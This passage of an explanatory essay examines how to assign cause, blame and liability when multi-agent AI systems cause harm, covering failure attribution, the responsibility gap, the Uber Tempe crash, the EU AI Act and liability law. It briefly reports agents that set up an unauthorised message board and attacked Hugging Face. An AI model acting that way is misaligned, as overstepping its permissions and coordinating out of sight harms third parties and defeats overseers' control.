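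The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. Some disagreement may still result from oversight, since a long run gives an expert many chances to miss a mistake. The experts also had a broader task than finding the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues' experts, who had a precise rule for choosing one cause, agreed fairly well when they first labeled separately, with scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

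Using newer language models, In and colleagues combined several answers from each model and scored it by how highly it ranked the steps that most experts had marked. All the models beat random ranking. But the researchers changed the models, the procedure and the score at once, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from accepting several answers.

Even with perfect information, a run may have no decisive error, or more than one. Suppose two workers each supply a wrong figure for a comparison that needs both to be right. Correcting only one figure leaves the comparison wrong, so neither error is decisive. In the revenue example, by contrast, correcting either the worker or the checker would have been enough.

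| Corrections made | Two wrong figures | Worker's error missed by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| First component only | Failure | Success |
| Second component only | Failure | Success |
| Both | Success | Success |
| Shapley value of each correction | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value divides the responsibility equally in both cases, but the engineer has to correct both workers in the first case and only the easier one to correct in the second. An engineer can therefore do more with a list of the smallest sets of corrections that would have prevented the failure than with the name of one component or a percentage for each. Finding these sets takes more reruns because the engineer has to test combinations of steps as well as single steps.

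Sometimes no agent's action explains the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) sets aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. In the other 88, it labels every step that contributed rather than choosing a single one.

The cause may also lie in the team's design, as it does in the largest group of failures in MAST. The two retail agents that reacted to each other's orders are an example. Correcting one $9,999 order would change little because the purchasing agent would soon place another. The retailer has to change the agents' conflicting targets, which it set before the run began, so an engineer will not find the cause by searching the log for a faulty step.

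## Who is responsible when many contributed

An engineer who traces the retailer's losses to its agents' conflicting targets knows what to repair. The retailer's owners may also ask who is to blame, who has to explain the losses and who should pay for them, and they cannot answer those questions from a log of the agents' actions.

### Cause, blame, accountability and compensation

"Responsible" can mean several things, and these can apply to different people. In the hospital example, one agent approves a blood thinner, another approves a painkiller, and the two drugs together make a patient bleed.

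- Causal contribution is what someone or something did that helped to produce the harm. Both approvals contributed, because the patient would not have bled without either of them.
- Blame requires a wrong choice. A manager who knew that neither agent could see the other's prescriptions, and switched them on anyway, deserves some.
- Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The hospital's medical director may have this duty because of her position, even if she did nothing wrong.
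- The duty to compensate is the duty to make good the loss. An insurer may have it without having contributed to the harm at all.

People arguing about responsibility often confuse blame with the duty to explain the harm or bear its cost. Even if nobody is to blame for the bleeding, someone may still have to explain it, and someone other than the patient may have to bear the cost.

### The problem of many hands

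The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, managers, engineers and hospital staff had all played some part in the overdoses.

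Applied to a system of components, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, could have foreseen it and could have avoided it.
2. When many people build and run a system, each of them knows and controls only a part of it.
3. If a harm arises from the way the parts combine, there may be no single person who could have foreseen and avoided it.
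4. Only individual people can be to blame.
5. Some harms that people produce together therefore have nobody to blame.

Thompson did not accept this conclusion. He argued that officials remain personally responsible for what they contribute, even when others contributed too. The third premise is also weaker than it looks. The programmers of the blood-thinner agent may never have heard of the painkiller agent, but they knew that patients take more than one medicine, so they could have foreseen this kind of harm, if not the particular case.

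Besides the problem of many hands, Nissenbaum listed three barriers to accountability in computing: people treat software faults as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of programs while refusing liability for them. Each of these excuses is easier to make when many people contributed, because everyone involved can blame someone else.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) makes a different argument. It concerns machines that learn, and would apply even if one person had built and operated the machine alone.

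1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to be able to predict and influence what it does.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its data and experience as well as on rules that its makers wrote.
3. In some cases, neither the makers nor the operators can therefore predict the behaviour or correct it in time.
4. In those cases, they are not responsible for it.
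5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. Nobody is responsible for what the machine does in those cases.

Philosophers now use the term for any harm for which no individual can be held responsible. The announcement for TU Delft's workshop *Collectives and AI systems* describes a talk by Hein Duijf that compares the gaps in technology with those in organisations. It also gives climate change as another example of many small actions that add up to harm.

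Both problems can occur together in a team of agents, because many people assemble it and each agent's behaviour comes partly from training. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, name three causes of the resulting difficulty in assigning responsibility. No single actor controls every link in the chain leading to the harm. The agents act faster than people can intervene. Existing legal and ethical rules assume that people make decisions one after another, so they fit poorly when many agents act at once and partly by chance.

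### Why a gap may not excuse anyone

Medsker and Virmani do not absolve the people involved. If an agent deletes a company's live database, people gave it permission to delete, designed its training and approved its use. They trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomous", which engineers use for a system that works without instructions at every step and philosophers in the tradition of Kant use for a being that can adopt moral principles for itself. A company that blames a failure on its system's autonomy is using the philosophers' meaning to excuse choices that people made.

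According to this reply, Matthias's first premise is false because people can control a risk without predicting each event. A dog's owner cannot know whom the dog will bite but can keep it on a lead. A company may not be able to predict which of its agents will start an unauthorised message board, but it can restrict their network access and limit how many run at once. Warnings also change what a company could have foreseen. OpenAI's staff had seen agents use such boards in May and June 2026, so the behaviour was no longer a surprise by July, though the attack on Hugging Face may have been.

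The reply is less decisive when the choices are spread across several firms. One firm may train the model, another write the orchestrator, a third supply the tools and a fourth deploy the system. Each firm's choices may be sensible given what it knew, in which case the problem of many hands recurs among the designers.

Some of these gaps exist only because nobody assigned a duty. If the hospital had made one pharmacist responsible for how the agents' prescriptions combine, the patient's family would know whom to ask. If it gave nobody this job, the people who should have assigned it are at fault. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, suggests testing whether company leaders can name the one executive who is responsible for the whole system, not just the vendor's model inside it. Neely is a consultant and offers no evidence that companies that pass this test have fewer accidents. Naming someone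 is also useless, and unfair to that person, unless they have the information and authority to stop the system.

Even if responsibility were assigned perfectly, no one would be to blame for some harms. Suppose the two drugs interact in a way not yet known to medicine, and everyone at the hospital did their job carefully. Looking for a culprit would be a mistake, but the hospital could still owe the family an explanation, and it could have agreed beforehand to pay for such injuries.

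### A number for responsibility

When several people did contribute, it seems natural to ask how much each of them did. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on how close each contributor came to being decisive. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that contributor. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

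Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. If any one of the six supporters had voted the other way, the candidate would have lost. No other vote has to change, so k = 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. Now suppose the candidate wins by 11 to 0. One voter's switch would change the result only if five others had already switched, making the vote 6 to 5. Here k = 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, the degree would be 1/501.

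The two measures of credit from the search for faulty components give different numbers for the same votes:

| Measure | Each winning voter, 6–5 | Each winning voter, 11–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the vote | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/11 |

Removing one vote at a time suggests that nobody elected the unanimous winner, which is absurd. The degree of responsibility avoids this, but it does not divide the result into shares. The degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and to about 1.8 in the unanimous one, so a court could not use them directly to split a bill. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same idea, warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

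The degree of responsibility separates cases that the Shapley value treats alike. When two workers each supply a wrong figure and a comparison needs both to be right, correcting one figure helps only if the other is also corrected, so each worker has a degree of 1/2. When a worker copies a figure wrongly and a checker misses it, either of them alone could have kept the error out of the report, so each has a degree of 1. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each party in both examples. When a hundred agents crash a website and sixty would have been enough, forty others would have to hold back before any one agent became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/41.

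The result also depends on how an analyst describes the situation. Suppose that in the unanimous election, five of the voters always follow their party's instructions. If the analyst counts a different instruction as a single change, that change switches all five votes, and each independent voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The same problem arises when agents follow a common orchestrator, because one different order could have changed what dozens of them did.

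### What the number leaves out

The formula assumes that the analyst knows all the relevant facts, and it doesn't account for what the contributors knew. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. All ten make the same choice to fire with the same knowledge, but the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0.

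They therefore define a separate degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the person considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. Each marksman thinks his rifle has a one-in-ten chance of being loaded, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient, but reasonably believed it would kill only one such patient in a hundred, the doctor's degree of blame is 0.01. If the patient's file contained a clear warning that the doctor should have read, an analyst can base the calculation on what the doctor ought to have known, and the degree of blame rises towards 1.

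The builders of systems with several components often could have known more than they did, so a firm that never tested its agents together cannot reduce its blame much by pointing out that it had no evidence of danger.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of both definitions, although these matter for moral judgement. The definitions also omit a person's role. If an alarm was off during a fire, and either the safety officer or a visitor could have switched it on, both failures to act can have a degree of 1, but only the officer had the duty to check. The formula is most useful for showing that many people can each be fully decisive for one harm, so blaming one of them does not reduce how much the others can be blamed.

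### Whether a group can be responsible

The argument from many hands assumes that only individual people can be to blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit reject this in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organised so that it represents its environment, has goals and can act on them. In the discursive dilemma, a group can even hold a position that most of its members reject.

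Agency alone does not make something responsible. A dog is an agent, but nobody puts it on trial. List and Pettit add three conditions:

- The group faces a choice that matters morally, between options that can be right or wrong.
- It can understand the options and obtain the evidence it needs to judge them.
- It has the control necessary to choose between them.

A company can meet all three conditions, because its board can receive a report that a product is dangerous, discuss what the company owes its customers and stop sales.

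In his interview with Franklin and Rachman, List describes such groups as the first artificial agents and names the Catholic Church as one of the oldest that still exist. He suggests that corporations offer a template for thinking about AI, though not every detail will carry over. Corporations also show how to close a gap in responsibility, because a court that cannot trace a harm to any employee, manager or board member can still hold the company liable and make it pay.

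### Whether a team of agents qualifies

Anthropic's research system can plausibly be described as one agent because it keeps a plan, pursues the user's question and acts by running searches. But this unity comes mostly from the lead agent, so the workers may be better described as its instruments than as members of a group.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such leader for the whole period. Some of them wrote that the attack was wrong and left, which shows that individual agents could produce moral judgements. But the message board had no reliable way to turn those judgements into a decision that bound the others. A veto stopped one email but not the attack. This counts against calling the board a responsible agent, even if language models understand the moral terms they use, which many philosophers doubt.

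A team can also outperform its members without being an agent. List mentions a study from the 1990s in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller took a class's most common answer to each question in a multiple-choice exam. These combined answers scored much better on average than the students did, but the combination had no goals and could not decide to study for the next exam. Majority votes among language models are similar, so their accuracy is not evidence that the group is an agent.

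In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, could qualify as responsible under certain conditions. Responsibility on this account does not require consciousness, which fits the comparison with companies. If AI systems ever became conscious, they might also have a stronger moral status, but List calls this very hypothetical.

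According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a critical reply, he also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if engineers have designed it to act morally or someone has agreed in advance to take over the liability. The reply objects that the first option demands too much of present technology, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. Its objection to the second is that an agreement to transfer liability fills a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

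The second objection is stronger for blame than for compensation. An agreement can settle who pays, because a hospital's insurer can compensate an injured patient without having done anything wrong, but the agreement doesn't make the insurer guilty. If the patient's family wants someone to admit a mistake, they need a person or an organisation that made one.

Calling the team itself responsible would help the family even less. A court can take a company's assets, but as List points out, it is unclear how one would punish an AI system. A team of agents normally owns nothing, so if its operator could pass all liability to it, victims would usually get no compensation. On List and Pettit's view, this transfer would also be illegitimate, because a group's responsibility does not cancel that of the people who designed and directed it.

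### Intelligence in the arrangement

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a person's) may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This possibility is a reason to look at whole systems. They compare it with earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the evolution of multicellular organisms. In the passages that Neely quotes, they describe an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, and locate a network's intelligence in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect its members.

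The essay is a forecast and does not show that such a network would meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility. But it does affect where to look for responsible people. If the connecting rules produce the network's abilities, the people who write those rules control more of what happens than those who supply a single model. Neely draws this conclusion but disagrees with the essay that it is unimportant who fills a role. He accepts that a person, an agent or a mixed group might do a job equally well, but argues that a named person has to own the system.

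Responsibility is harder to assign when the system keeps changing. If an orchestrator creates new agents and gives them new permissions, the designer may not know what the system looks like an hour later. But the designer decided to let it change, and could have required a person to approve new permissions.

A related paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), describes a debating "society of thought" inside every reasoning model. If that is right, having many parts cannot by itself excuse a system or make it responsible, since even the simplest chatbot would then be a society. Responsibility depends on how the parts reach decisions and who can change or stop them.

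### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo, had an experimental driving system and a human operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The main source on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to prevent new ones and does not assign fault or blame.

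The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the test vehicle's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Expected to stay where it is |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Expected to stay still or to drive along the next lane |
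| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected to stay still, then to ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the way; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the way; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, and with it the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

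The planning software then waited for one second before acting, as Uber had programmed it to do in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Braking at Uber's maximum rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced this to about 17 miles per hour, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds that assumes the brakes reached full force at once.

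The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The vehicle avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the figures are probably optimistic.

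### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put it 34 per cent of the time. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up 1 second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

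Uber had put two people in each vehicle. In autumn 2017, after a tablet had made it simpler to record events, it removed the second person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The division that ran the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan.

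The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to deal with their inattention. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

### Applying the concepts

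The degree of responsibility does little to rank these contributors. Judging by the simulations and the view of the road, the crash probably would not have happened if the operator had been watching, if Volvo's braking had been active, or if Herzberg had used a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed, also avoided the crash. Each factor was decisive given the others, so each has a degree of 1, and any ranking has to depend on what the contributors knew and what their roles were.

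Suppressing the brakes, switching off Volvo's system, and testing software that could not yet predict how people would cross were each tolerable if an alert operator could take over. Uber weakened that shared safeguard when it removed the second person from the car. The connection between these decisions is easy to miss when each is considered alone. Someone responsible for examining the whole arrangement could have noticed it, but the head of operations also had to act as safety manager.

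Matthias's responsibility gap was small in this case. Learned components may have caused the changing classifications, but people chose to discard the object's history, to make no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and to delay braking. The danger was also foreseeable, because operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered them.

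The driving system arguably met the conditions for being an agent, since it represented the road, had a destination and controlled the vehicle. Unlike the system, Uber could weigh a pedestrian's life against the inconvenience of a false alarm, and it had the evidence and the power to change the tests. On List and Pettit's account, the company itself is therefore a candidate for responsibility, in addition to any manager who made a particular decision.

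### The moral crumple zone

The contributors faced different legal consequences, and only the operator received a criminal sentence. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

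In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how such operators can be blamed for an automated system's failure even though they had limited control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

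The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The operator had more control than the term suggests, because she could see the road and could have braked at any moment. Blaming her was not in itself a mistake, since she also broke a rule she knew.

But Uber had given her a task that people predictably do badly. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had learned from the 18 earlier cases that some operators used their phones, and it left her alone with a system that would warn her only when it was too late. Elish's concept fits this part of the case well, because the operator's real fault made it easier to overlook the decisions that had made one person's attention the last protection for everyone on the road.

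Uber changed those decisions before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each vehicle, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history and lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

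## What the law and records require

Uber made most of the decisions behind the Tempe crash, so investigators could find much of the evidence at one company. Evidence is harder to gather when several companies supply the components and software chooses which ones work together.

Suppose D, an online clinic, prepares prescriptions with a system it bought from company X. A customer needs a medicine whose dose is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. X's orchestrator searches a public directory and assigns the calculation to an agent from company Y. That agent calls company Z's tool, which looks up the customer's weight and returns "176" in one field and "pounds" in another. Y's agent ignores the unit and calculates a dose of 176 milligrams instead of about 80. D's pharmacist approves the dose on a screen that doesn't show the weight, and the customer ends up in hospital.

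No one chose this combination of components, and X had no dealings with Z. In Europe, the AI Act sets out what the companies must do to prevent such harm, and liability law determines who compensates the customer.

### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for private purposes. X is therefore the provider of the prescription system, and D is its deployer. Y is the provider of its own agent, but Y and Z are both suppliers to X's system.

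The duties below apply to high-risk systems. X's system would be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, which is likely for software that calculates doses.

| Company | Role in X's system | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| X | Provider | Make sure the system meets the Act's requirements, keep its logs and correct faults |
| Y | Supplier of an AI system | Agree with X in writing on the information and help X needs |
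| Z | Supplier of a tool | The same, if the duty reaches suppliers that X did not choose |
| D | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. If the customer fell ill in October 2026, none of the duties in the table would apply yet.

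### Agreements along the value chain

Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

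An agreement between X and Y could have specified the unit for body weight. But X's orchestrator found Y during the run, so X and Y had no agreement. X could comply by letting the orchestrator choose only suppliers that have accepted X's terms, and by requiring those suppliers to use only approved tools. The orchestrator could then no longer use the other suppliers in the directory. It is less clear whether X also needs an agreement with Z, because the Act covers tools "used or integrated" in the system but doesn't mention a supplier's suppliers.

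Another company takes over the provider's role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. D would become a provider if it sold X's system under its own brand. If Y had built its agent for general arithmetic, X would arguably have changed the agent's purpose by using it for doses. Y would then have to tell X about known limitations and failure modes, unless Y had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

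A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) says that such a change is particularly hard to distinguish from expected adaptation in agents. Choosing an agent from a fixed list would be expected behaviour if X had assessed its system with that list. But X could hardly have assessed every agent in a public directory if the orchestrator could choose any of them.

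CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the provider of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone combines the model with particular tools. This is a reasonable defence for the firm that trained the model behind Y's agent, but a weaker one for X, which built the system that combined the parts. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also includes misuse resulting from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

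The Commission planned further guidelines for 2026 on value-chain responsibilities, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). These guidelines could clarify how Article 25 applies to suppliers chosen by software.

### Compensation under EU product liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) entitles people to compensation for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. By contrast, a fine under the AI Act would not pay the customer's hospital bill. Member states must write the directive's rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective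 products*. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an older version of X's system under the new rules.

The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over a network, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The four companies' positions would be as follows:

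- X is liable if its system does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". A system that prescribes more than twice the correct dose would be hard to defend.
- Y is liable if its agent was a defective component that made X's system defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from X's design or instructions, for example because the orchestrator had told its agent that all weights were in kilograms.
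- Z is probably not liable, because its tool returned the correct weight and unit.
- D is not liable under the directive merely for using the system, but would be if it had presented the system as its own product. The customer can still sue D under national contract or negligence law.

X is also liable for a defective component if the connection to it was within X's control, meaning that X made, authorised or consented to the connection. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer does not consent "merely by providing for the technical possibility of integration". X could therefore argue that it only made integration with Y's agent possible. The customer could reply that X made the connection, because X's software searched the directory, chose Y's agent and sent it the task.

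The customer's argument seems stronger, because the note concerns consent to what a third party does. But the new rules do not yet apply, so no court has settled the question. Even if X won on this point, its own system might still be defective because it gave a dangerous task to an agent that nobody had checked. According to the notes, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

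### Joint liability and proof

If X and Y are both liable, the directive makes them liable "jointly and severally", so the customer can claim the full amount from either. If the harm comes to €60,000, the customer can collect all of it from X, which can then seek a contribution from Y under national law. If Y is bankrupt, X bears the loss instead of the customer. X and Y can usually divide the cost between themselves by contract, but the contract cannot reduce the customer's claim. X also cannot reduce the claim by arguing that the pharmacist should have noticed the error.

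The customer must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order a company that the customer is suing to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule that requires it to keep logs.
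- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the customer only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The customer does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The companies can rebut each presumption with evidence. For instance, Y could produce a log showing that its agent converted the weight correctly and that X's orchestrator later replaced the result.

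The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data, except for property used only for work and data used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if a similar chain of agents had made the customer pay too much for a flight, the customer would have to rely on other laws.

National differences will also remain. The directive normally excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict this defence. The defence would not help much in the dosage case, because a test with weights in pounds could have revealed the problem.

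### California's rule against blaming the AI

California took a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who proposed the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

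If the customer sued in California, X could not escape liability by saying that the orchestrator chose Y's agent by itself. Y could not blame its agent's autonomy for the wrong calculation, and D could not blame the autonomy of the whole system. This rules out one use of the responsibility gap as an excuse, but the companies can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and present evidence that others were at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments in September 2025 clarified its effect on such defences and evidence.

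X could therefore blame Y's agent for ignoring the unit, and Y could blame X's orchestrator for not giving one. Both could blame D's pharmacist. The section does not specify how a court should divide the fault between them.

That division can affect how much the customer receives. In an ordinary negligence case in California, each defendant pays for non-economic harm, such as pain, only in proportion to its own fault. If a jury assigned Y 30 per cent of the fault and Y was bankrupt, the customer would lose 30 per cent of the compensation for pain. Under the European directive, the customer could collect that part from X if X was also liable.

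### Whether liability law assumes a single agent

In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that current liability law assumes a single agent. Her argument has five steps:

1. Current rules assume that a person authorised a particular AI system to act and that a court can identify its developer.
2. When an orchestrator chooses agents from several companies at run time, no person has chosen that combination.
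3. The harm may come from how the agents interact, not from the output of any one of them.
4. Without a record of each handover, the victim can hardly prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault.
5. Legislators should therefore require such records, a verifiable identity for each agent, and explicit rules for dividing liability between companies.

She supports the argument with three doctrines that American courts might use. The component parts doctrine governs when the maker of a part is liable for the finished product, and she argues that it assumes someone chose the parts in advance. Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's acts, and she says it requires a principal who authorised the specific actions. Rules on joint wrongdoing require evidence of what each party contributed.

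Her account of respondeat superior is too strict, because an employer can be liable for a delivery driver's crash without having authorised the driver's mistake. Assembly Bill 316 bars every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from raising the autonomy defence, although she writes that it does not specify which of several companies loses that defence. The bill does not settle how to divide the fault among them.

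Existing law also gives the customer several ways to recover the loss. Under the European directive, which Srinivasan's post does not discuss, the customer could claim the full amount from X if X's system was defective, without proving whether the unit was lost at X, Y or Z. X and Y could have agreed in advance who would bear the cost, as companies in other supply chains do. X wrote the rules the orchestrator used to choose Y, much as a builder may let a foreman hire subcontractors.

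D also had its own duties. It decided to let software prepare prescriptions and had its pharmacist approve a dose without seeing the weight. A court could find that careless without reconstructing the chain of agents.

These replies do not refute the strongest part of Srinivasan's argument. A contract binds only the companies that agreed to it, and a run may combine components belonging to companies that have never dealt with one another. D may have followed X's instructions, used the screen that X designed and had no way to see that Y was involved. Joint liability protects the customer, but X still needs evidence to recover money from Y. Without that evidence, the cost falls on whichever company is easiest to sue, and a careless supplier has less reason to improve.

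Her argument is therefore weakest when a person suffers an injury that the European directive covers. It is stronger for purely financial losses, negligence cases in which each defendant pays its own share, and disputes between the companies.

Srinivasan offers three possible rules for dividing liability: full liability for each company, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. In the dosage case, the presumption would fall on X, which is reasonable because X could have restricted the directory or tested the agents in it. The presumption would also give X a reason to keep good records, since they would be its best defence. But Y would have less reason to be careful if X could seldom prove what Y's agent had done.

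### Records that could reconstruct the case

Whatever rule a court applies, an investigator has to find out where the system lost the unit. Srinivasan proposes that every handover should record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The dosage case needs a few more entries:

| Record | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Y's agent, version 4.2, and the language model it ran on | Whether an update had changed its behaviour |
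| Selection | Three agents in the directory, with the reason for choosing Y's | Whether X had set sensible criteria |
| Assignment | "Calculate the dose", with no unit for weight | Whether the orchestrator left something out |
| Permissions | May read the customer's weight but not change the order | Whether an agent exceeded its authority |
| Messages and tool calls | Z's tool returned "176" and "pounds" | Where the unit disappeared |
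| Approval | The pharmacist approved the dose without seeing the weight | Whether a person had a fair chance to notice |
| Outcome | D dispensed 176 milligrams, and the customer went to hospital | Whether this run led to the harm |

Each company holds only part of this record. X's log may show that it sent a task to Y, while Z's log shows a request for a weight at about the same time. If there are thousands of runs each hour, an investigator cannot safely match these entries by time alone, so the components need to pass on a common case number with every message. OpenTelemetry, a project that develops standards for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions, according to Srinivasan.

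The records also have to last long enough to be used in a claim. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so X would not have to keep Y's logs. The liability directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but in most cases no later than ten years after the product reached the market. The customer could therefore bring a claim in time and find that the companies had lawfully deleted the logs. X would still have the system's technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years, but it describes the system's design, not what happened in a particular run.

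### Agent identity and delegation

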